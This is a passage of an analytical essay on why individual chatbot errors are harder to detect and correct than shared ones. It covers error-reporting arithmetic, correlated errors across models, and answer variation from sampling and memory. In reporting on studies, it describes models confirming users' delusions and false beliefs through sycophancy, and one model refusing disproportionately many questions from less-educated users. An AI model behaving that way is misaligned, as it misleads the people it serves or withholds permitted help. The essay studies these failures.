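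Metaxa and Engler worry mainly about political information, and they want researchers to regularly ask models the same questions, as their AI Watchman system does. This would record errors that many users are likely to meet, but it would reveal much less about errors that depend on one user's history. They don't claim that individual errors are worse than shared ones.

### The arithmetic of detection

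Suppose each person who receives a false answer has a probability q of noticing and reporting it, and people notice independently of one another. If n people receive the same error, the probability that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 0.1 percent and 10,000 people receive the same error. The probability that nobody reports it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005 percent, so the probability that somebody does is above 99.99 percent. If the 10,000 people instead receive 10,000 different errors, each error has only a 0.1 percent chance of being reported. About ten are reported, and the remaining 9,990 or so go uncorrected.

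In both cases, about ten people report a problem. With a shared error, the first report can lead to a correction for all 10,000, and the other nine make it more credible. An editor who waits for three separate reports before investigating will get them 99.7 percent of the time if the error is shared, but will never get more than one if it is individual.

Many errors fall between these extremes, and the chance of a report depends heavily on how many people share them:

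| People who receive the same error | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

Errors about local questions reach few people. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported for NPR on how chatbots handled voters' questions. One example, retold in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), came from a study of seven chatbots. Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Few people outside the district have a reason to ask about those deadlines, and only some residents would ask Claude. If 100 of them received the wrong date, the chance that anybody reported it would be less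 than one in ten.

The 0.1 percent figure is an assumption that combines two things users do at very different rates. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted faults in AI answers. Participants noticed the specific fault in 40 to 50 percent of the faulty answers and named it in 30 to 38 percent. People probably notice fewer faults in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to review the answer.

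Users report errors much less often than they notice them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only 4 percent of which contained any feedback from the user. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong", and it went to the chatbot rather than to anyone who could publish a correction. They also interviewed 16 users. When a conversation went badly, many rephrased the request, started again, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves, and some inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback. If 40 percent of users notice an error and one in 400 of those tells somebody who can act on it, then 0.1 percent of all users report the error usefully.

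Individual errors are harder to correct for the people who don't notice them. Suppose 10,000 people receive wrong answers, and 4,000 of them notice while 6,000 don't. If the error is shared, a report from any of the 4,000 can lead to a correction for the other 6,000. If the errors are individual, each report concerns only the answer given to the person reporting it, who already knows it is wrong, so nobody alerts the 6,000. Shared errors are worse when people notice them but don't report them, because other recipients remain misled, whereas a user who notices an individual error has dealt with it even without telling anyone.

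### The cost of correcting one person at a time

If a fact-checker needs four hours to establish the truth and publish it, correcting an error shared by 10,000 people takes about a second and a half of work per person. Correcting 10,000 separate errors would take 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, and no newsroom would do this for articles that each interest one reader. Even the legal ruling against Air Canada settled only one customer's claim.

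Users can check the answers they receive, but they have to check the true ones as well. If one answer in 100 is false and each check takes five minutes, a user will spend more than eight hours, on average, for each error found. If an error is shared, one user's check could spare all the others the work.

Users also investigate faults together. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how ordinary people find harmful behaviour in the systems they use, sometimes where professional auditors would struggle, because they know when it occurs. This should work best for faults that repeat, because when one person posts an example, others can try the same thing and see the same fault. If the error was individual, the others will probably get a correct answer, or a different wrong one, and may conclude that the first person made a mistake.

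One remedy is to collect the private conversations. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a community system that gathers users' transcripts and their reports of whether each conversation failed. Participants reported failure in 30 percent of conversations with follow-up prompts and in 12 percent of those with a single prompt. Failed conversations averaged about six user messages, compared with three in successful ones. Longer conversations are also harder for others to reproduce, because each answer depends on what came before. Without the transcripts, outsiders would have little chance of seeing many of these failures. But users can only report failures they notice, so if a user believes a false answer, the conversation will probably be counted as a success.

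### Whether users notice independently

The near-certainty of detecting a shared error depends on users noticing it independently. If no user knows the truth, q is zero and adding users doesn't help. Inherited misconceptions come closest to this case. At the other extreme, almost anybody who asks how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" can count them. A single average for q hides this difference.

Suppose users can never recognise half of all errors, while each user has a 0.2 percent chance of noticing and reporting any error in the other half. The average chance is still 0.1 percent. But the chance that 10,000 users expose a shared error drops from near certainty to 50 percent, because adding users doesn't help expose the unrecognisable half. Among 10,000 individual errors, about ten still come to light. In the most extreme case, everybody recognises and reports one error in 1,000 and nobody recognises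 the rest, so shared errors come to light no more often than individual ones.

The way a chatbot presents its answer can also affect all of its users at once. In part of the *Is That Clear?* experiment, the chatbot first asked the participant a clarifying question. Participants then reported 23 percent of the faults adjacent to the question, compared with 37 percent of other faults. If a chatbot asks everyone the same question, they may all become less likely to catch the same mistake.

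Dependence of this kind can remove the advantage of shared errors but can't reverse it. As long as the average user is equally likely to report a shared error or an individual one, a group is at least as likely to expose an error as one of its members. Shared errors would be harder to detect only if sharing made the average user less likely to report them. It might, since agreement between users can discourage them from checking.

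The drop would have to be very large, however. If agreement cut each user's chance of reporting an error from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, ten thousand independent users would still expose it 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for an individual error. The two would be equal only if the chance fell to one in ten million. That is believable for an old and popular misconception, but much less so for an error made by a model, because some of the 10,000 people will usually know the subject or have an older book about it.

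### When individual errors matter

The calculation so far counts every error equally, but many individual errors are trivial. A wrong birthday for a local politician, for example, will harm hardly anyone. Others, like the opposite misreadings of the river's length, cancel out and would matter little if society relied only on the average belief.

Errors about medicine, law and voting are different because people often act on the answer once and can't undo the result. A tenant who reads that she has 30 days to appeal against an eviction, when the real limit is ten, may find out only after the deadline has passed. The harms don't cancel out either, because nobody gains a vote when somebody else loses one by missing a deadline. If one in 100 of the 10,000 individual errors caused serious harm, 100 people would be harmed. At a reporting rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that even one of their cases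 is reported would be less than one in ten.

Consequential errors are not rare. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in the midterm study were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 percent. Neither figure measures how many of the errors were individual, since voters in the same place who used the same chatbot may have received the same wrong date.

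The clearest individual errors concern the user's own life. If an AI wrongly tells a user that their colleagues are spying on them, no newspaper can publish a correction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076 percent had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. The AI most often did this by agreeing with what the user already believed, and the most common subject was what some other person thought or felt.

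These users may also be especially unlikely to notice the error. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Such signs appeared in only 0.048 percent of conversations in the main sample, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people can act on a false belief without mentioning it to the chatbot.

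The same research shows that a developer can see patterns that outsiders can't. A privacy-preserving tool sorted the conversations into groups, such as stories of persecution or claims to be a prophet, and summarised each group without exposing individual chats. Although each user heard a different falsehood, the groups suggest that many of these errors had a common cause, probably the model's tendency to agree. The tool would be less useful for an error such as a wrong birthday, which looks no different from a correct one unless somebody checks it.

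### Outbreaks and sporadic cases

A shared error resembles an outbreak of food poisoning, in which two or more people fall ill after a common exposure and their cases form a cluster that investigators can trace. An individual error resembles what investigators call a sporadic case, one they haven't linked to any others.

Ebel, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Characteristics of Sporadic and Outbreak-Associated Foodborne Illnesses, United States, 2004–2011*, counted both kinds among laboratory-confirmed infections at ten US surveillance sites:

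| Bacterium | Confirmed cases | Share linked to an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | 42,939 | 0.5% |
| *Listeria* | 1,080 | 5.2% |
| *Salmonella* | 53,851 | 5.9% |
| *E. coli* O157 | 3,847 | 19.0% |

Most cases were therefore sporadic, and Ebel and colleagues write that the food sources of sporadic illnesses "typically are unknowable". In outbreaks, investigators can compare what several patients ate, but even then they identify the food only about half the time. *Foodborne Illness Outbreaks Reported to National Surveillance, United States, 2009–2018* reports that officials named a confirmed or suspected food in only 36 percent of 8,131 single-state outbreaks.

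The outbreaks that investigators solve may also give a misleading picture of other cases. Weller, Verlander and colleagues (2026) found in *Epidemiology of Campylobacteriosis Reported to the Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network* that only 351 of 92,980 *Campylobacter* cases from 2014 to 2023 belonged to a known outbreak. Infections had risen over two decades while outbreaks became smaller but no more frequent, so sporadic illness probably drove the increase. The researchers warn that the foods behind outbreaks may not be those that cause most illness. Fact-checkers who see mainly shared errors could likewise misjudge which errors AI systems make most often.

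But cases classed as sporadic are sometimes related. *Disease Risks from Foods, England and Wales, 1996–2000* reports that contaminated ice cream infected an estimated 224,000 people across the United States in 1994. Officials formally recognised outbreak cases only in Minnesota, and without an unusually detailed investigation they would have counted most of the victims as sporadic cases. Better tracing can link seemingly sporadic cases to an outbreak. *Retrospective validation of whole genome sequencing-enhanced surveillance of listeriosis in Europe* compared the genomes of *Listeria* bacteria from 2,726 patients in 27 countries. Slightly under half of the cases were sporadic. About a third of the rest belonged to clusters that crossed borders, and pooling the countries' data revealed such clusters several months earlier on average.

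Some AI errors that look individual may be shared, like the ice cream cases. Thousands of people may have received the same wrong answer and never compared it with anyone else's. The bromide advice could be one of these errors. Pooling transcripts might expose them, but it would not make a truly individual error easier to see.

The analogy is imperfect. People with food poisoning feel ill and may see a doctor, whereas a false belief has no symptoms until it causes harm, so surveillance of AI errors has less evidence to draw on. But a doctor can treat an infection without knowing which food caused it. Similarly, a voter can get the right deadline from the election office without knowing why the chatbot gave a wrong one, if she has some reason to ask.

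## How often different AI models make the same mistake

If a second chatbot named a different deadline, that voter could have a reason to check. Asking another AI model takes little effort, but how much it helps depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistake. On the exam questions that researchers mostly use to measure this, the second model repeats the mistake far more often than an independent source would, but comparing answers still has some use. Researchers also disagree about how much of this agreement counts as monoculture, though that matters less to the voter.

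### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face and the other Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they took only the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. They left out right answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

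| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance levels differ because a HELM question has three wrong options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Some pairs of models agreed almost every time both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

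Having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. According to the HELM regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 percent. This is a problem for users who check one model's answers against another's, because they would naturally choose the two best models they can find.

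These percentages probably overstate how often models agree on errors in everyday use. Exam writers often include a wrong option designed to tempt, and two unconnected students might both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this with 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how strongly wrong answers attract models in general. On average, pairs still agreed more than expected, by about 14 percent of the largest possible excess. But the calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every question, so hard questions may account for some of this excess.

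Some models also favour particular answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the models kept favouring the same letters. The pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably doesn't explain why the most accurate models agree. Still, people asking a chatbot a question don't give it a list of wrong answers to choose from, and without one it can be wrong in more ways. That may be one reason Tan and colleagues, who had models write their own answers, found little overlap between different models' self-consistent errors.

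### Similar models that rarely all fail

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested two opposite worries about AI decisions. One is monoculture, where different models all treat a person the same way. The other is that equally accurate models treat the same person differently, so the outcome depends on which model a decision-maker uses. They ran 50 models, from small open ones to the leading commercial systems of the time, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

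Kim and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they simulated hiring. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3 percent if each firm had ranked applicants at random. But some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

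Factual questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and three of those were arguably unfair, because one relied on a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. Yet when models erred on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company had made them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, resembled Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5.

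Somebody who polled all 15 models would therefore nearly always get the right answer from at least one of them, but might not recognise it. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The average model scored only about 75 percent, so a user who didn't know which model was best would still gain almost ten points by following the majority. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help therefore seems too harsh. But if the models' errors had been independent, the majority of 15 models of average accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

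### Allowing for hard questions

Kim and colleagues calculated their chance levels without accounting for how hard each question is. Jo and two co-authors, one of whom had also worked on the Kim study, showed how much this matters. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 5 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 30 percent. Two unrelated models will both err on about 0.25 percent of the easy questions and 30 percent of the hard ones, or about 15 percent of the whole test. An analyst who knew only the overall error rates would expect 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and would calculate an error correlation of 0.30 between the two models.

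To allow for difficulty, Jo borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Its formula for the chance that model j gets item i right is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns the sum into a probability. Jo fitted the formula to each answer option separately, so difficulty here also includes how tempting a particular wrong option is. Applied to HELM and Hugging Face data, the formula explained most of the agreement that earlier researchers had counted as excessive. For some pairs of models, the excess even became slightly negative.

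The formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it cannot establish that the models were close to independent. Suppose five pupils copied from one another and all got question 7 wrong. To a teacher who has only these five papers, question 7 looks hard. The shared mistake becomes suspicious only if other pupils find the question easy.

Jo found the same thing with AI models. When Jo analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared to agree hardly more than the difficulty of the questions would predict. As Jo added other companies' models, the estimates of difficulty became less extreme and the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same happened with simpler programs that predict people's incomes. Forty programs of one type looked unrelated when Jo analysed them alone, but looked alike once Jo added programs of other types.

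Strong monoculture is therefore the hardest to measure, because too few models differ from the rest to show which questions are hard in themselves. Asking the same models more questions wouldn't fully solve this. Jo proves that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain away any pattern of agreement, so analysts have to decide how much agreement to let it explain on grounds other than the data. Jo leaves open whether there is monoculture among the HELM models. Their agreement may come mostly from the difficulty of the questions, or the models may be too similar to tell. The Hugging Face models are more varied. They formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them, rather than how accurate they were or which subjects they were good at, and Jo concludes that some monoculture exists there.

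### What a comparison still catches

A voter who compares two chatbots' answers will be misled if both give her the same wrong deadline, whether they do so because the question is hard or because one model was trained on the other's output. The useful measure for correction is therefore the raw correlation between the models' errors, without adjusting for question difficulty.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among 15 recent models from nine companies. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder test. The correlation was only slightly lower for models from different companies than for models from the same company (0.46 versus 0.53 on the easier tests, and 0.38 versus 0.40 on the harder one).

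Suppose two models each err on 10 percent of questions, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors. If the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 46 percent. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as on HELM. The table compares their expected results on 1,000 questions with those of two independent models that pick among three wrong answers at random.

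| Outcome | Correlated models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 846 | 810 |
| One right, one wrong | 108 | 180 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 18 | 7 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 28 | 3 |

The first model makes 100 errors. The correlated model gives a different answer in 72 of those cases, compared with 97 for an independent one. When the correlated models agree, they are wrong about 3 percent of the time, which is much better than the 10 percent for one model alone but about eight times the rate for two independent models that agree. Comparing the models' answers is therefore still worthwhile, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When the two differ, the user must also find out which answer is right, and in this example each model is right equally often. These results are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different sets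 of models and the 60 percent figure comes from multiple-choice tests.

The cause of the agreement affects what to try next. If a question is hard for everyone, a third opinion of any kind may not help. But if the models err because of how developers train them, a person or an older reference book may easily give the right answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has trouble counting Ds, a task that is easy for people. Jo's formula can't separate these cases because it estimates difficulty only from models.

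### Forecasts measured against one outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* measures errors in a way that inflates the correlations between models. In it, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, which suggested that the leading models were nearly interchangeable. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three models with this mean correlation are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones.

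Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome. Take two programs that answer every question with a random probability, unrelated to each other and to events, and suppose their forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two programs' errors is then

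0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than for any of Spiro's pairs, although the programs have nothing in common.

The figures in the paper allow a rough correction. They include Brier scores, which are the averages of the squared errors. GPT-4o's was 0.183, Claude's 0.161 and Gemini's 0.182, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions. Suppose that all of this 0.084 was pure chance that nobody could have foreseen. Chance of this kind adds the same amount, u, to each model's error variance and to the covariance between any two models. Removing it gives a corrected correlation of

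(C − u) / √[(V₁ − u)(V₂ − u)]

where V₁ and V₂ are the two error variances and C is their covariance. For GPT-4o and Claude, the variances are about 0.169 and 0.156 and the covariance is about 0.133, so the correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.63. The average over the three pairs falls from 0.77 to about 0.53, and the three models are then worth about 1.5 independent ones instead of 1.2. The right value of u is uncertain. It could be smaller, because the Metaculus community also makes avoidable mistakes, or larger, because the community could follow the news while the models saw only the question and some background.

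An estimate of how well people could correct AI forecasts should leave out errors caused by unforeseeable chance. If an event surprised everybody, no check made beforehand would have exposed the forecast as wrong. Errors on hard factual questions are different, because the answer exists and somebody could look it up.

The correlation also leaves out an error that all three models share. They overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, but the calculation subtracts each model's average error before comparing the models. A user who averaged the three forecasts would still overestimate by about 11 points.

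Questions with numerical answers avoid the problem of a shared yes-or-no outcome. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59 on the main set of questions, and between 0.37 and 0.60 across four sets. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty models provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. A shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones would not fully explain the correlation.

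### The models of 2026

Most of the models tested by Spiro and by Kim and colleagues are now out of date. If better models share more of their errors, the older figures could be too low for current models. The newer evidence mostly points to substantial correlation between models' errors, although one comparison found almost none.

Chen extended the test to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, and some of the 17 problems may be flawed, as several of the hardest Colombian law questions were.

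Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't reveal how often a whole group is wrong together. In the earlier example, three sources erred in pairs and were never all wrong at once. If instead all three are wrong together on 15 percent of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 15 percent, each source still errs on 30 percent of questions and the correlation between any two is still 0.29. But a user who asks all three now gets only wrong answers on 15 percent of questions, whereas before at least one answer was always right. Researchers who report only correlations between pairs, as Spiro does, therefore leave out how often all the models are wrong together, which matters a great deal to a user who consults several.

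Multiple-choice tests may also hide questions that no model can answer, because with dozens of models and four options, at least one model will often guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent.

Two other comparisons give different results for the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two AI responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. In a group of six leading models, adjusting for the difficulty of each case, estimated from weaker models' errors, left the correlation at about 0.47 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

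On the first dataset, this adjustment does little to answer Jo's challenge, even though a separate group of models supplied the measure of difficulty. The errors of the strong and weak models had a correlation of only 0.07, so what is hard for a weak model indicates little about what is hard for a strong one, and the adjustment had little to remove. The low correlation also means that a weak model can give a strong one a much more independent second opinion than another strong model can, but the weak model is also much more likely to be wrong.

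By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its comparison. Correlations within a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found, but the comparison used only 62 tasks, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36. The studies also measure error differently, so their results may not conflict.

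Web search could make shared errors more or less common. Manrique and colleagues tested models without internet access, but many chatbots now search the web. Two chatbots that find the official page may both give the correct deadline, even if neither had memorised it. They may also both repeat an April Fool's story they find online, an error that comes from neither one's training.

### Narrow answers and false answers

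Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, measured how varied the claims in AI answers are. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. A program then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. To measure variety, they used a formula that ecologists apply to species:

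D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. If a model makes 100 different claims equally often, D is 100. If it makes one of them most of the time, D is much lower.

GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. The top 40 pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, which is 18.7 percent more. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported that GPT-5 was 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16 percent.) Variety increased over three years in every model family except Qwen. Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

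Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so these results don't measure how often the models were wrong. A model's answers could vary little and all be true, and some of the extra variety in a web search could be false claims. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday would score higher for variety than three correct answers. The study also doesn't measure how often two models make the same mistake, because it scores each model separately.

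Variety still matters for correction, because a reader who sees only one version of a claim has less reason to doubt it. When a chatbot leaves out a competing account that a search would have turned up, the reader is less likely to notice an error. But the omission helps the reader if the competing account is the false one.

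## How much one model's mistakes vary from user to user

Many people use only one chatbot. They can check an answer by asking again, or by asking a friend who uses the same chatbot, but this helps only if the chatbot's mistakes vary. Its mistakes vary a great deal on some questions and hardly at all on others.

### Three questions

Suppose a million people put the same three questions to a chatbot. When they ask what year a village church was built, 70 percent get the right year and the other 30 percent are split evenly among thirty wrong years. When they ask for the capital of Australia, 70 percent get Canberra and 30 percent get Sydney. When they ask how many times a letter occurs in a certain word, they all get the same wrong number.

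| | Church | Capital | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who get the right answer | 700,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Users who get each wrong answer | 10,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a second user's answer contradicts a misled user's | 99% | 70% | 0% |

The chatbot is equally accurate about the church and the capital, so its accuracy doesn't tell us how easily users would discover a mistake. Someone given a wrong year for the church will almost certainly hear a different year from the next person they ask, but 29 percent of the time that year will be wrong too. Someone told that the capital is Sydney has a 70 percent chance of being contradicted by one other user, and a 97 percent chance of being contradicted by at least one of three. On the letter question, users wouldn't discover the mistake by comparing answers, however many others they asked.

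Each wrong year for the church misleads 10,000 people only because so many people ask about it. If only twenty people ever ask, about six will be misled, probably each by a different year.

### Why two users get different answers

Language models write an answer in small chunks of text called tokens. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

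pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose "Canberra" has a 70 percent chance and "Sydney" 30 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become 84 and 16 percent, and near zero every user gets "Canberra". One draw can determine the rest of the answer, because each later token depends on those before it.

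But a low temperature doesn't add knowledge to the model. If Sydney had been the more likely token, every user would get Sydney at a temperature near zero, and no user's answer would contradict another's.

Models differ in how much the temperature affects their consistency. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) gave open models a multiple-choice exam ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, the small model Llama-3-8B chose the same option at least nine times on 53 percent of questions, but at 1.0 it did so on only 11 percent. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 98 and 94 percent.

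Users also word their questions differently, and some questions contain mistakes. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on questions about that day's BBC News stories. Among models that answered 88 to 96 percent of well-formed questions correctly, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent when the question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64 percent of the time. A reader who misremembers where a summit took place may therefore get a false answer that a reader who remembers correctly would not.

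The language of the prompt also matters. Every model in that test did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Two Hindi speakers who compare answers may therefore find the same mistake. In an earlier example from the 2024 elections, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that how much Microsoft's Copilot moderated its answers about elections depended on the language of the prompt. The paper also found large differences between chatbots.

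An answer also depends on which web pages the chatbot finds. Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70 percent of errors to the chatbot finding the wrong source or no relevant one. When the chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. A misleading page may therefore affect only one of two users if their searches return different pages. If that page comes first for everybody, they will probably all get the same false answer.

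### Memory and agreement

A chatbot that remembers its users can give them different answers to the same question. It may also bend an answer towards what a user believes, which researchers call sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested memory and sycophancy together in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a question on which the misconception would lead to a wrong answer. They gave the model either the whole earlier conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had saved from it.

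When GPT-5.2 had the whole conversation, it switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 1.1 percent of the science and medicine questions that it had otherwise answered correctly. When it had saved notes instead, it switched on 2.6 to 3.7 percent. On moral questions, which had a widely accepted answer, the rate rose from 5.7 percent with the whole conversation to between 18 and 41 percent with notes. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and leave out the chatbot's correction. With one of the memory systems, the rate on moral questions fell from 42 to 7 percent when the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation.

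Memory probably explains only a small part of a model's factual errors. GPT-5.2 got about 12 percent of the science and medicine questions wrong with no earlier conversation, and about 14 percent wrong with saved notes. Memory can also cause shared errors. If thousands of users have mentioned the same misconception to a chatbot, it may repeat that misconception to all of them while giving everyone else the right answer.

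Access to a user's history may reduce accuracy more in weaker models. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play learners who asked larger models, the teachers, for help with factual questions. When the teacher had access to the learner's history, the accuracy of the learner's final answers fell by an average of 10.5 percent. The teachers were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the study had no human participants.

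Information about a user's traits seems to matter less than information about their beliefs. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles with traits such as age, education and personality. On factual questions, the profiles did not systematically make the models more sycophantic, but a user who challenged the answer did. This fits the results on memory, because a profile without false beliefs gives the model nothing false to agree with.

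Profiles can still lower accuracy in other ways. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026) describes a test of three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Researchers put a short biography of the user before each question. Accuracy fell most for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers of English. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11 percent of these users' questions, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. Mistakes like these might be common to a whole group of users.

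The tendency to agree also seems to hold across users. In *OP-Bench* (2026), turning memory on made the wording of answers more deferential and agreeable for every simulated user, whatever their background.

### Repeated-question audits

Researchers can measure how much answers vary by asking the same question many times. For an early audit, *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh and colleagues ran 28 prompts about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine four times on each of three chatbots in October 2023. Depending on the chatbot, 27 to 44 percent of answers departed at least partly from what experts had judged accurate. The accuracy of answers to identical prompts could vary by more than 50 percent between runs.

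Answers varied much more on some questions than on others. All three chatbots consistently rejected the claims that Nazis ruled Ukraine and that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre. But when asked how many Russian soldiers had died, they gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000, compared with the experts' range of 120,000 to 240,000.

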